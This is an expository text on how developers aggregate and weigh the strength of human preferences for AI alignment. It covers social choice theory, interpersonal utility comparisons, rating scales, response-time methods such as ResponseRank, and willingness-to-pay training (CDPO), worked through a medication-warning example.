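Majority voting violates the first condition. If option C, a one-line answer with no warning, is included again, 30 of the warning's supporters might rank the options A, B, C and the other 30 might rank them C, A, B, while the 40 opponents rank them B, C, A. Then A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 70 to 30, and C beats A by 70 to 30, so there is no consistent ranking. The Borda count avoids these cycles but violates independence, which is why adding C could move B ahead of A even though nobody had changed their mind about those two.

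Sen extended Arrow's theorem by showing that no acceptable rule exists even when every person supplies cardinal utilities. Under independence, a rule must rank A against B using only each person's utilities for A and B. Ben's are 0.2 and 1. But his unit and zero are arbitrary, so we can multiply his utilities by 0.0125 and add 0.4975, which gives 0.5 and 0.51. Ben's preference now looks weak, but a rule that does not depend on arbitrary scales must treat both versions alike. It can therefore use only the fact that Ben prefers B, and Arrow's original proof applies.

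Ben's preference looked large because his gap between B and A is four times his gap between A and D. Some rules drop independence to use this information, for example by measuring each person's gaps against the distance between their best and worst options. These rules produce a ranking, but they treat those distances as equal across people, which is an interpersonal comparison whether or not the developer intended one. A slider with 100 positions therefore does not solve the problem by itself.

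Comparable units solve Arrow's problem in the sense that adding up utilities then satisfies all of his conditions, restated for utilities. But they do not permit every rule people might want. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, argues that even when both levels and differences are comparable, the available rules must ignore a range of concerns about distribution.

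### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Harsanyi derived the case for adding utilities from assumptions about rational choice. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, summarize the aggregation theorem from his *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955). Suppose that each person's preferences between gambles fit a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility scale and that the group's ranking of gambles does too. Suppose also that the group follows its members when they agree: it is indifferent if they all are, and it prefers one gamble if somebody prefers it and nobody objects. The group's ranking must then follow a weighted sum of individual utilities:

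$$W = \sum_i w_i\, U_i$$

The agreement condition makes the group's value for an option depend only on the members' utilities. Each member values a coin toss between two options at the midpoint of the two options' values, and so does the group. The function from the members' utilities to the group's value therefore preserves midpoints, which makes it linear, so the group's value is a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

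The theorem requires only that the weights be positive. In the medication example, A wins if the weight on each of the 60 is more than about 5.3 times the weight on each of the 40 (32 divided by 6), and B wins if it is less. Requiring equal weights does not determine a particular sum until people share a unit, because a weight of 1 on Ana's first scale is the same as a weight of 0.1 on her stretched scale.

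Harsanyi argued in 1955 that the weights in his theorem could have an objective basis with enough factual information about individuals, but would otherwise depend on value judgments. Even with that information, the theorem covers only one fixed set of preferences at a time, so it does not imply that weights suited to one group of participants would suit the next.

### Imagining being someone else

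Harsanyi compared people using what philosophers call extended preferences. Ana has an ordinary preference if she would rather have the warning than not have it. She might also have an extended preference, such as preferring to be Ana without the warning than to be Ben with it, where being Ben includes having his medicines, habits and tastes. One person's extended preferences rank both situations together. If they also cover gambles, they provide a common unit for measuring how strong each person's preferences are.

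Harsanyi expressed the idea as a formula:

$$U_i(A_i) = V(A_i, R_i)$$

Here *A*<sub>i</sub> is person *i*'s situation, *R*<sub>i</sub> is the list of psychological characteristics that explain their tastes, and *V* is the set of psychological laws that are the same for everyone. Anyone who knew *V* could work out Ben's utility from his situation and characteristics. Harsanyi admitted that we know very little about *V* and that our estimates are likely to be wrong for people whose background differs greatly from our own.

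Some philosophers doubt that extended preferences make sense, because Ana cannot become Ben. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, think they do make sense. A sick person can prefer to be well while knowing that they will stay sick, so a preference does not have to be for something possible.

A more serious difficulty is that judges may disagree. Harsanyi claimed that everybody has the same extended preferences once the descriptions include whatever caused each person's tastes. The philosopher John Broome replied that this confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. Greaves and Lederman borrow his example of Olga, who values academic life, and Neil, who values a banker's income. Olga would rather be an academic with an academic's tastes than a banker with a banker's tastes, while Neil prefers the reverse. Even if Olga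 learned everything that gave Neil his tastes, she might not change her mind, because her own upbringing still shapes how she values the two lives.

Ana and Ben might well disagree in the same way about how bad it is to be Ben and read an unwanted warning every day.

Kopec and Wang had each of their students privately write down utilities for four snacks. Each group then tried to agree on whose favorite snack mattered most to them. The sample answer gives first place to Cade, a vegan with a strong reason to reject everything except the snack bar. The students then checked whether their private numbers fit the group's order. Reasons like Cade's help people reach agreement, but a slider does not collect them.

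If the judges still disagree, someone has to combine their extended preferences, and Arrow's problem arises again. Greaves and Lederman consider counting one person as better off than another only when every judge agrees, and find that this leaves most pairs of people incomparable. They recommend looking for rules that drop independence.

Judges can also disagree with a person about that person's own life. Olga may think so little of banking that she would rather live as an academic even if she had Neil's tastes. Greaves and Lederman show how such disagreements can produce a circular ranking. Suppose Ana and Ben each prefer policy 1 to policy 2 for themselves. Suppose also that every judge would rather be Ana under policy 2 than Ben under policy 1, and Ben under policy 2 than Ana under policy 1. If we respect all these preferences, the order from best off to worst off is Ana under policy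 1, Ana under policy 2, Ben under policy 1, Ben under policy 2, and then Ana under policy 1 again.

Requiring judges to defer to each person about that person's own life would prevent the circle, but Greaves and Lederman find no easy way to justify this requirement. One possible justification is that a rational and fully informed judge never contradicts the facts about who is better off. If such judges may still differ about everything else, a single dissenter makes two people incomparable, and any country will have a dissenter. If their preferences must match the facts exactly, the judges all agree, but the theory becomes circular because it defines being better off in terms of rational preferences, and rational preferences in terms of being better off.

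These objections apply to extended preferences as a theory of well-being. A developer could still ask a panel to make such comparisons and average the answers. But the average would describe the panel's opinions about Ana and Ben, and a different panel might give a different exchange rate.

### Comparisons as ethical judgments

The economist Peter Hammond treats interpersonal comparisons as ethical judgments. On this view, someone who says that Ben's gap is larger than Ana's is making a judgment about whose interests should give way when the two conflict. If a developer accepts the reported gaps as a guide to each person's own preferences, and adds the warning because it thinks that maximizes the weighted sum, it has judged that one unit for a supporter is worth more than 5.3 units for an opponent.

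Robbins would have agreed that the judgment is ethical, but then it gives the decision no independent support. "B is better because the 40 care more" means something like "B is better because the 40 should count for more", which the 60 dispute. An openly ethical exchange rate still has some use, because a developer who publishes it before collecting any answers and applies it to every question cannot adjust it later to get a preferred result.

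### Equal tops and bottoms

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995) that preferences allow one kind of comparison between people, but that nobody should want it. He took literally the idea that utility only shows how high a person ranks an option.

Ordinal rankings don't determine whether a middle position in one person's ranking is higher or lower than a middle position in another's. Counting the options above and below does not help, because the number of options depends on how finely we divide them. Greaves and Lederman mention a proposal of this kind that measures a gap by the number of places it spans. This is the Borda count, so adding or removing an option such as C can again change the winner.

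Hausman argued that cardinal utilities can be compared between people if they have a highest and a lowest point. A person at the bottom of their ranking has no satisfied preferences, so nobody else's preferences can be less satisfied. Likewise, nobody's can be more satisfied than those of a person at the top. We must therefore give everyone's bottom the value 0 and everyone's top the value 1. This fixes a common unit, because the distance from bottom to top is then the same for everybody. The ranking has to cover everything the person can conceive of, so the scales on which Ana and Ben gave D a 0 would not qualify.

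Hausman found it unacceptable that someone who can imagine extraordinary bliss is counted as worse off than a less imaginative person in the same circumstances, because their actual life ranks lower on their own scale. He concluded that welfare cannot be the satisfaction of preferences. Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, similarly rejects the view that all information about well-being comes from preferences, because he argues that it rules out interpersonal comparisons.

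In a critical note on Hausman's paper, Ruth Weintraub argues that his case for the 0-to-1 rule fails. She also objects to his assumption that a theory of well-being is untenable unless it permits ethically acceptable comparisons, since the same test could undermine other plausible theories. Even if Hausman is right, a developer who stretches everyone's ratings to the same minimum and maximum cannot cite him in support, because his rule applies to a person's whole range of preferences and he used it to argue against the theory of well-being behind it.

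### Welfare and strength of opinion

Most of this dispute is about welfare, or how well people's lives go, but consultations about AI usually collect opinions. A person can hold a strong opinion about a rule that will hardly affect them. The economist Arthur Pigou, in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951), distinguished the intensity of a desire from the satisfaction of fulfilling it. People sometimes want things that turn out to disappoint them. Ben, for example, might get rid of the warnings and later need one.

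Greaves and Lederman note that a preference theory of welfare has to leave out preferences that do not concern the person's own life, such as those that lead people to give to charity. Leaving them out can change the winner. Suppose that only five of the 40 opponents take medicines every day, and the other 35 object to warnings because they think an assistant should not lecture adults. If we count all preferences, B still wins by 32 to 6. If we count only effects on participants' own lives, and the 60 were thinking of themselves, B's total falls to 4 and A wins with 6.

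Comparing the strength of people's preferences requires different evidence from comparing their welfare. Greaves and Lederman point out that if welfare consists in pleasure, or in goods such as health, we can compare people by their brain states or their circumstances. A developer could find out who is at risk from a drug interaction, but that would not show whether one person's objection to being lectured is stronger than another's wish to protect strangers.

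For opinions, the most direct position is what Greaves and Lederman call "primitivist". It holds that one person's preference can simply be stronger than another's, as we assume when we say that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does. They think the idea is promising but little explored. If it is correct, surveys have a real difference in strength to measure, but the idea provides no method for doing so.

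Participants cannot know which comparison a developer has in mind unless the question makes it clear. Someone who never takes medicine could honestly answer "not at all" when asked how much a medication warning would affect them, and "very" when asked how important it is that assistants include one.

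## Collecting strength labels and reading strength from response times

Participants' answers depend on the response format as well as the wording of the question. Four formats are common, and each lets a developer infer something different about a person's preferences.

In a graded comparison, raters say which of two responses is better and by how much. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) examined whether people want a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. Participants chose among "A much better", "A slightly better", "about the same", "B slightly better" and "B much better".

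On an agreement scale, raters see one response and a claim about it, such as that it is toxic, and usually choose from five answers ranging from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used such scales for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities.

Kirk and colleagues used the other two formats. Their participants scored up to four responses to the same prompt on a slider that hid the number, so that earlier scores would not influence later ones. In the importance items, participants reported how much it mattered to them that a chatbot be factual, creative, safe and so on.

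| Format | Example answer | What it shows about one person |
|---|---|---|
| Graded comparison | "B much better" | This gap is larger than one they call "slightly better" |
| Agreement scale | "Strongly agree" that a response is toxic | They object to it more firmly than to one that got "agree" |
| Slider | 85 for one response, 40 for another | An order for all the responses, with rough gaps |
| Importance item | 90 for warnings, 20 for tone | Which issue matters more, but not which side they take |

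Agreement scales are the easiest to misread. Someone who chooses "strongly agree" that a response is rude may be certain that it is slightly rude, or may think it is very rude. Neither shows how much the person minds. A developer can measure that directly with an importance item, then combine it with a vote by giving the importance score a plus or minus sign to match the vote. The result is called a signed strength.

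The option a person appears to prefer can even depend on the format. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites older experiments in which people chose A over B but then gave B the higher number. Few datasets can be used to check for this, because most use a single format. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) is an exception, collecting 25 ratings from 1 to 5 for each response and 25 strong-or-weak comparisons for each pair.

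### The size of a step

To turn labels into numbers, a developer has to choose the distances between them. For one of their training methods, Ali and colleagues converted the five answers about a desirable quality into rewards of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. This makes the step from "disagree" to "neutral" one and a half times as large as the step from "strongly disagree" to "disagree". Equal steps of 0.25 would have been just as defensible but can give a different result. If one response gets two "agree" answers and another gets one "strongly agree" and one "neutral", both average 0.75 with equal steps. With the unequal steps, the first response averages 0.8 and the second 0.75.

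In the medication example, suppose the 60 say that adding the warning (A) is slightly better and the 40 say that leaving it out (B) is much better. If "slightly" counts as 1, B wins whenever "much" counts as more than 1.5. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) counts a clear preference as twice a slight one in one of its measures. With that weight, B would win by 80 to 60, but with a weight of 1.4, A would win by 60 to 56. The participants' labels don't determine which weight is right.

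### Asking the same person twice

A strength label is of little use if the same person gives a different one a few days later. In the memory study, participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history. Only one answer used their personal details. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First answer | Pairs judged again | Same side the second time |
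|---|---|---|
| Much better | 46 | 34 (74%) |
| Slightly better | 29 | 17 (59%) |
| Total | 75 | 51 (68%) |

People seem to change their answers more often when their preferences are weaker, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. But the difference of 15 percentage points has a standard error of about 11, so it could easily be due to chance. The test also overstates how often weak preferences change sides, because it counts a move from "slightly better" to "about the same" as a change. And the researchers report only whether people picked the same side, so we don't know how often people who answered "much better" gave the same answer three days later.

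Repeated answers could also help with the problem of step sizes. If someone picks a response with probability *p* each time, they pick the same side twice with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

A repeat rate of 74% implies a *p* of about 0.85, and 59% implies about 0.71. On the Bradley–Terry scale these are gaps of 1.7 and 0.9, so "much" would be worth about 1.9 times "slightly", which is above the 1.5 that B needs. Seventy-five answers are far too few to rely on, and the calculation ignores ties. A larger repeat test would let a developer estimate the ratio instead of assuming it.

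The memory researchers discarded the "slightly better" answers because their consistency was low, which left 291 judgments for the modeling experiments. That may be reasonable for testing a reward model, but in a public consultation it would give mild preferences a weight of zero. All 60 supporters of the warning would be excluded, and B would win by 40 to 0.

People can use a five-point scale consistently when they are not rating their own preferences. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate how similar two responses were, then later rate some of the pairs again in reverse order. Of 24 repeats on each scale, they gave the same answer 16 times for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and their two answers never differed by more than one point. This is another small test, but it suggests that the number of points on the scale is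 not the main problem.

Sliders leave more room for inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues searched Kirk and colleagues' data for pairs of exchanges that had very similar prompts and were scored by the same person. In 136 of the 683 pairs (20%), the scores were at least 15 points apart. The texts were identical in 44 of those 136. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. We can't use those 44 cases to estimate how often people contradict themselves on identical text, because the researchers selected them for their large differences.

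A second dataset, PluriHarms, does show how often people's scores change when text is reworded. In it, 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. A person's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a rephrased version.

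Dropping inconsistent raters can change the outcome. The more consistent half of the raters in PluriHarms scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not neutral noise. Part of the link between consistency and higher scores may be arithmetic, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. In the medication example, the 60 people with mild preferences are the most likely to waver, so filtering for consistency would mostly remove supporters of the warning.

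### What a finer scale did for a trained model

Ali and colleagues tested whether finer-grained ratings improve a model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five responses on five qualities, for a total of 27,375 ratings. All the prompts concerned gender, and the researchers used an uncensored model to write the responses so that some would be offensive.

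For the experiment on scales, the researchers made a three-point version of the toxicity ratings by merging "strongly agree" with "agree" and "strongly disagree" with "disagree", and a binary version by also dropping the neutral answers. They then trained seven language models on each version with DPO and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' outputs from 0 to 1.

| Version of the ratings | Change in toxicity after training |
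|---|---|
| Five-point | −0.242 |
| Three-point | −0.225 |
| Binary | −0.198 |

The five-point data reduced toxicity about 22% more than the binary data did, but most of that gain probably did not come from the extra information about strength. Going from the binary to the three-point version, which only restores the neutral answers, accounts for 0.027 of the total difference of 0.044. Distinguishing strong from mild answers accounts for the other 0.017. The binary version also had fewer ratings to train on, which could have hurt its results regardless of how coarse the scale was.

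The training method also limits what the experiment can show about intensity. Ali and colleagues used the standard DPO loss. It depends on which of two responses was rated higher but, unlike some other loss functions, ignores the size of the difference. With this loss, a finer scale helps by breaking ties, since it ranks "strongly agree" above "agree" instead of treating them as the same answer.

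Participants also never saw a binary or three-point scale, and they might have answered differently if they had. The outcome measure was a toxicity score from GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time on 50 responses. A lower toxicity score does not show that the model better suits the people who rated it, especially when they disagree about what is toxic.

In another experiment, Ali and colleagues combined the ratings of each response into one. Averaging them reduced toxicity by 0.229, while majority voting, which ignores the distances between answers, reduced it by only 0.158. This is limited evidence for keeping strength, because the gap may come partly from how ties were broken. Each response had only about three raters, spread over five possible answers, so many responses had no majority. The researchers broke these ties at random, and majority voting did little better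 than taking one rater's answer at random, which reduced toxicity by 0.146.

### Ends, middles and words

People also have different habits when using scales. Ali and colleagues cite survey research showing that some respondents favor the extremes while others stay near the middle. A tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content can also distort answers.

Many of the importance ratings that Kirk and colleagues collected bunched near the top of the scale. Participants gave factuality, fluency and helpfulness average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. When they rated the same qualities after a conversation, the scores bunched even closer to 100. A participant who gives everything 95 may be telling the truth, but a developer can't tell from those ratings which quality to sacrifice when two conflict. Participants were much more divided on whether a chatbot should reflect their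 values, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

The same word can mean different things to different raters. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another comforting and a third practical. Asking the same rater again won't reveal this, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently.

Differences between groups are therefore hard to interpret. Ali and colleagues found that men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's, and that Black participants' odds of rating a response as more emotionally aware were 44% higher than White participants'. Either a difference in judgment or a difference in how the groups used the scale could explain these results. If a developer adjusts each group's scores to the same average, real differences of opinion could disappear. Without adjustment,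 differences in how groups use the scale could be mistaken for differences in preference strength.

### Why a free scale rewards exaggeration

Even people who use a scale in the same way may have a reason to misreport. Suppose the developer in the medication example uses a scale from −10 to 10, as OpenAI did in its collective alignment work, and adds up the answers. Positive numbers favor the warning. If people answered honestly and in proportion to the gaps of 0.1 and 0.8, each of the 60 would answer +1 and each of the 40 would answer −8.

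| Who answers with the maximum | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 320 | B |
| 29 of the 60 | 321 | 320 | A |
| 29 of the 60 and all of the 40 | 321 | 400 | B |
| Everybody | 600 | 400 | A |

Whatever others answer, a supporter of A can never hurt A's chances by moving from +1 to +10, and can sometimes make A win. The same is true of opponents who move to −10. So someone who cares only about the outcome always does at least as well by giving the extreme answer as by answering honestly. Once everyone answers this way, the totals are just the vote count multiplied by 10, and the scale provides no more information than a yes/no vote.

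The result is less predictable if only some people exaggerate. In the second row, A wins because 29 people overstated a mild preference while everyone on the other side was honest. The outcome then depends on which side is more willing to exaggerate, or has a campaign telling its supporters to do so.

Taking the median answer instead of the sum removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it also ignores how strong the preferences are. With 60 answers above zero and 40 below, the median is above zero however large the numbers are, so A wins as it does in the vote. Graded comparisons limit exaggeration because "much better" is the strongest answer available. But if "much" counts as 2 and everybody chooses it, A wins by 120 to 80, the same ratio as in the vote.

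Paid annotators who will never use the resulting model have little reason to misstate how strongly they feel. People who expect to live with a rule have more reason to, particularly if the developer announces in advance how it will combine the answers. A free scale is risky with these respondents because they can give the strongest answer to every question without giving anything up. Budgets and quadratic voting limit this because a stronger answer to one question leaves less for the others.

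### What a fast choice suggests

A developer can also try to infer strength without asking for it, for example from how long a person takes to choose. Psychologists often explain the link between strength and response time with the drift-diffusion model, which Kaufmann and colleagues use in some of their simulations. The model assumes that a person accumulates noisy evidence for each option until the balance reaches a threshold for one of them. A larger difference in utility moves the balance more steadily toward the better option's threshold, so the person tends to choose faster and make fewer mistakes.

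If the balance starts halfway between two thresholds at *a* and −*a*, the average time to decide is

$$T = \frac{a}{v}\tanh\!\left(\frac{a v}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where *v* is the gap in utility and *σ* is the amount of noise. Take *a* = 1 and *σ* = 0.4. Ana, who mildly prefers the warning with a gap of 0.1, needs 5.5 seconds on average and picks the wrong option 22% of the time. Ben, who wants the warning gone and has a gap of 0.8, needs 1.25 seconds and almost never errs.

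In this model, the chance of picking the preferred option has exactly the Bradley–Terry form, with a reliability β of 2*a*/*σ*². A careful person, who waits for more evidence, has a higher threshold and so chooses more consistently but more slowly. Response times can therefore help distinguish a careful person with a small gap from a careless one with a large gap.

Response times do not establish a common unit between people, however. If we multiply Ana's threshold, gap and noise all by 10, neither her choices nor her response times change. Choices and times therefore reveal a person's gap only relative to that person's own noise. Comparing Ana's gap with Ben's would require assuming that they have the same amount of noise, which response times cannot test.

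In practice, response time also depends on how fast someone reads, how long the texts are and whether they are interrupted. Someone who has argued about medication warnings for years might answer quickly out of habit.

### ResponseRank, step by step

Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank, a method that uses response times without assuming that a given number of seconds means the same thing for everyone.

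1. Group the comparisons so that times within a group are comparable, usually by annotator. With texts of varying length, also group by length.
2. Write each comparison with the chosen response first, so that its score gap should be positive.
3. Sort the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest. The fastest one should have the largest gap.
4. Add an artificial last item, the anchor, with a fixed score of 0.
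5. Train the reward model to make these rankings as probable as possible.

The last step uses the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The chance that comparison *q* comes next, out of the set *C* of items not yet ranked, is

$$P(q \text{ next}) = \frac{e^{s(q)}}{\sum_{k \in C} e^{s(k)}}$$

where *s* is the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one.

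Suppose Ana makes three comparisons in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds, and the reward model gives them gaps of 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5. The probability of ranking the comparisons from fastest to slowest, as her response times do, is 0.505 × 0.506 × 0.622, or about 16%. If the gaps were in the opposite order, the probability would be about 4%, and training would push the model toward larger gaps for her faster comparisons.

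The anchor preserves the information about which response she preferred. If the model scores a rejected response above the chosen one, the gap is negative and the comparison tends to rank below the anchor, which training penalizes. Without an anchor, the rankings would constrain only the relative sizes of the gaps. A group with a single comparison and the anchor gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula, so a developer can mix data with and without response times.

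This procedure never compares Ana's response times with Ben's, so even a slow reader's fastest choice goes to the top of that reader's own list. The procedure can still change the winner in the medication example. Suppose all 100 participants also answer a question about tone, on which they agree. The 60 who chose A answer the tone question faster, and the 40 who chose B answer the medication question faster. When I fit the model's two gaps to these 100 lists by maximum likelihood, B scores about 0.47 above A, whereas Bradley–Terry puts A ahead by 0.41. If the two groups' speed orders are swapped, A leads by about 1.5.

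Fitting a single reward model to everybody's lists therefore still involves some interpersonal comparison, because the top of each list has the same influence on the model. If Ben cares little about the warning and even less about tone, his objection to the warning counts as much as a passionate one.

### How well the method recovers strength

Kaufmann and colleagues used the Pearson Distance Correlation to check whether a reward model had learned the sizes of the gaps between responses as well as their order. It takes random pairs of items and correlates the true size of each gap with the size the model predicts, ignoring which item has the higher utility. A value of 1 means that the predicted gaps are exactly proportional to the true ones, and 0 means that the model has learned nothing about them. Stretching or shifting the utility scale doesn't change the result. Calculating it requires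 the true utilities, so it is mostly limited to simulations.

They ran such simulations with invented utilities and response times, 50 training comparisons, and five groups that worked at different speeds. They generated the response times in three ways and repeated each test 100 times.

| Simulated times | Distance correlation: Bradley–Terry | Distance correlation: ResponseRank | Accuracy: Bradley–Terry | Accuracy: ResponseRank |
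|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.53 | 0.67 | 77.7% | 82.1% |
| Random noise | 0.53 | 0.68 | 76.9% | 80.8% |
| Drift-diffusion | 0.50 | 0.56 | 76.3% | 77.7% |

ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry with only 61–83% of the data. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked everyone's times together instead of within groups, the distance correlation fell to 0.33–0.42, below Bradley–Terry's. The gains were smallest with drift-diffusion times, which were the noisiest. All three simulations assume that stronger preferences produce faster choices, so they test whether the method can use that link, but not whether it holds for real annotators.

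The test on real data was less encouraging. MultiPref is a dataset in which 227 annotators compared chatbot responses, with four annotations for each pair. It records how long each annotation took and whether the preference was slight or clear. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on one randomly chosen annotation per pair and used different signals to rank the comparisons by strength. They then scored the reward models on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2.

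| Signal of strength | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Stated strength | 53.2 |
| Agreement among raters | 55.6 |

Response time did no better than a random order. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect the recorded times were too crude because they included the time annotators spent on extra ratings and written justifications. A developer who wants to use response times would have to record separately when annotators make their choice and keep the task simple.

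Using stated strength improved the score by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. One reason may be that annotators chose "slight" more often than "clear". The method forms a ranking by pairing a "slight" comparison with a "clear" one from the same annotator. A third of the comparisons could not be paired, so for those the method used only which response the annotator preferred. On held-out MultiPref data, stated strength raised accuracy from 70.9% to 73.9%. But plain Bradley–Terry reached 74.2% when the researchers stopped its training earlier, so the improvement may have little to do with strength.

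### Agreement is not intensity

Agreement among raters was the best signal in the MultiPref test, with a gain of 3.0 points. Using it also matched the final Bradley–Terry score with about 30% fewer comparisons. But agreement measures how many people prefer the same response, and a large majority may have only a weak preference.

The score that Kaufmann and colleagues used combines the two. Each clear preference for the chosen response adds 1, each slight one adds 0.5, preferences for the other response subtract the same amounts, and the total is divided by the number of raters. The gain therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from strength and how much from the number of people on each side. The score also draws on all four annotations, while the Bradley–Terry model saw only one. (Extra information was not enough by itself: when the researchers fed the same scores into Bradley–Terry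 as target probabilities, the improvement was only 0.5 points and not significant.)

Agreement may still be useful for training a reward model, since a response that nearly everyone prefers is safer to train on than one that divides people. But it is a poor measure of how much people care, because it doesn't distinguish weak preferences from strong, opposing ones, which is what a public consultation most needs to do. Four raters who all slightly prefer A produce a score of 0.5, as do three who clearly prefer A and one who clearly prefers B. If two raters clearly prefer A and two clearly prefer B, the score is 0, the same as if all four had no preference.

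## Asking people to spend money or points

Participants give up nothing by choosing a strong answer on a rating scale, and the scale's numbers have no fixed meaning. Asking what people would pay is meant to solve both problems. Willingness to pay is the largest sum a person would give to have one response instead of another. If Ben would pay up to $8 to get rid of the medication warning, then at $9 he would rather keep his money and put up with it.

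### What a dollar measures

Whitfill and Slocum chose money because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, whatever the prompt.

This works for one person if each extra dollar is worth the same to them, which Whitfill and Slocum assume throughout. For small sums the assumption is mild, since someone who has just spent $5 is hardly any poorer. The payment is then

$$w = \frac{\Delta u}{\lambda}$$

where Δ*u* is the gap in utility between the two responses and *λ* is what a dollar is worth to that person. Ben's *λ* is the same for every question, so if he would pay four times as much to change the warning as to change the tone, his gap is four times as large. Ana's *λ* may be different from his.

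Suppose Ana's gap of 0.1 and Ben's gap of 0.8 are on the same scale. If a dollar is worth 0.1 to each of them, Ana would pay $1 to keep the warning and Ben would pay $8 to remove it. If Ana instead earned ten times as much as Ben, and a dollar were worth a tenth as much to her as to him, she would pay $10. Measured in dollars, she would then seem to care more than Ben, although her gap is still an eighth of his.

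If the 60 supporters of the warning are all like Ana and the 40 opponents are all like Ben, B wins by $320 to $60 when incomes are equal. If the supporters all have the richer Ana's income, A wins by $600 to $320. A wins once a dollar is worth less than about a fifth as much to the supporters as to the opponents.

Dollar totals, unlike totals of slider scores, can show whether one side could compensate the other and still benefit. In the second case, the 60 could give each opponent $9 and still come out ahead, so everybody could gain from adding the warning. But a consultation doesn't pay anyone compensation, so the 40 would lose. And by Robbins's argument, observation can't settle what a dollar is worth to each side.

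### Five labelers and 25,000 prices

Whitfill and Slocum collected over 25,000 such judgments in a dataset called CardinalPrefs. The prompts and responses came from Anthropic's public preference data and from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, ranked pairs of responses and typed in the most they would pay to move from the worse response to the better. They reported that the extra question made each item take roughly 6–10% longer, though nobody seems to have timed this formally.

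In some rounds, the labelers gave one reference improvement the value 1 and rated the others relative to it, so some figures in the dataset are relative values, not prices. The labelers earned about $15 an hour, with bonuses for agreeing with each other, which may have encouraged them to guess a typical price instead of reporting their own. Even so, agreement on a small separate set was only about 67%.

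One published example shows a high price of 6.34 for a proper answer to a question about data structures. The rejected response is only "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. The labeler was right to value the proper answer, but a file-handling fault may have produced the large gap. The low-priced example, at 0.13, compares two acceptable explanations of the term "nuclear family".

### Does training on prices help?

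Whitfill and Slocum changed the DPO objective to use the prices. Their version, cardinal DPO (CDPO), trains the model to favor the chosen response by an amount that matches the stated price.

CDPO's squared error in predicting the prices was 56% lower than DPO's on judgments held out from training. Whitfill and Slocum take this as evidence that the prices contain information that Bradley–Terry scores miss. This evidence is weak because CDPO is trained to minimize this error, while DPO is not. A model that had learned nothing about preference strength could also beat DPO on this measure by keeping all its predicted gaps small.

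The paper's most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so a labeler could read all the differences and decide which model was better overall. The labelers first chose and priced the responses to each prompt, then picked a model. Each training method used the prompt-level answers to set a single number, the mix between the two models, and succeeded if the mix favored the model the labeler had picked.

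| Cases | DPO correct | CDPO correct |
|---|---|---|
| All 401 | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| The 48 on which the methods disagreed | 33.3% | 91.7% |

Over all 401 cases, the difference is 7.0 percentage points, or 28 more correct choices, with a standard error of 1.4, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. (The second row adds up to more than 100% because either choice counts as correct when a labeler likes both models equally. Judging by the figures, this happened in 12 of the 48 cases.) In most cases the labeler wanted the model that won more prompts, and strength of preference made no difference.

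Two features of the design may make CDPO look better than it is. The researchers piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after it gave promising results. Labelers who had just put prices on three prompts might also have chosen a model by adding up those prices. Still, the test shows that one person's prices can predict that person's trade-offs, which comparisons alone cannot do.

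In a second experiment, Whitfill and Slocum replaced the labelers with a reward model and treated its scores as the true utilities. They trained Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023, with CDPO, which used the size of the score gap between two responses, and with DPO, which used only which response scored higher. The CDPO model's responses had a 50% higher average score. It also did better after 2,000 training steps than the DPO model did after more than 14,000, and most of its advantage came from pairs with medium or large gaps. But the simulated labels had none of the noise in human prices, and the responses were graded with the same kind of score used to make the labels, so these results are closer to a best case.

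The last experiment used the same training procedure with the human prices.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

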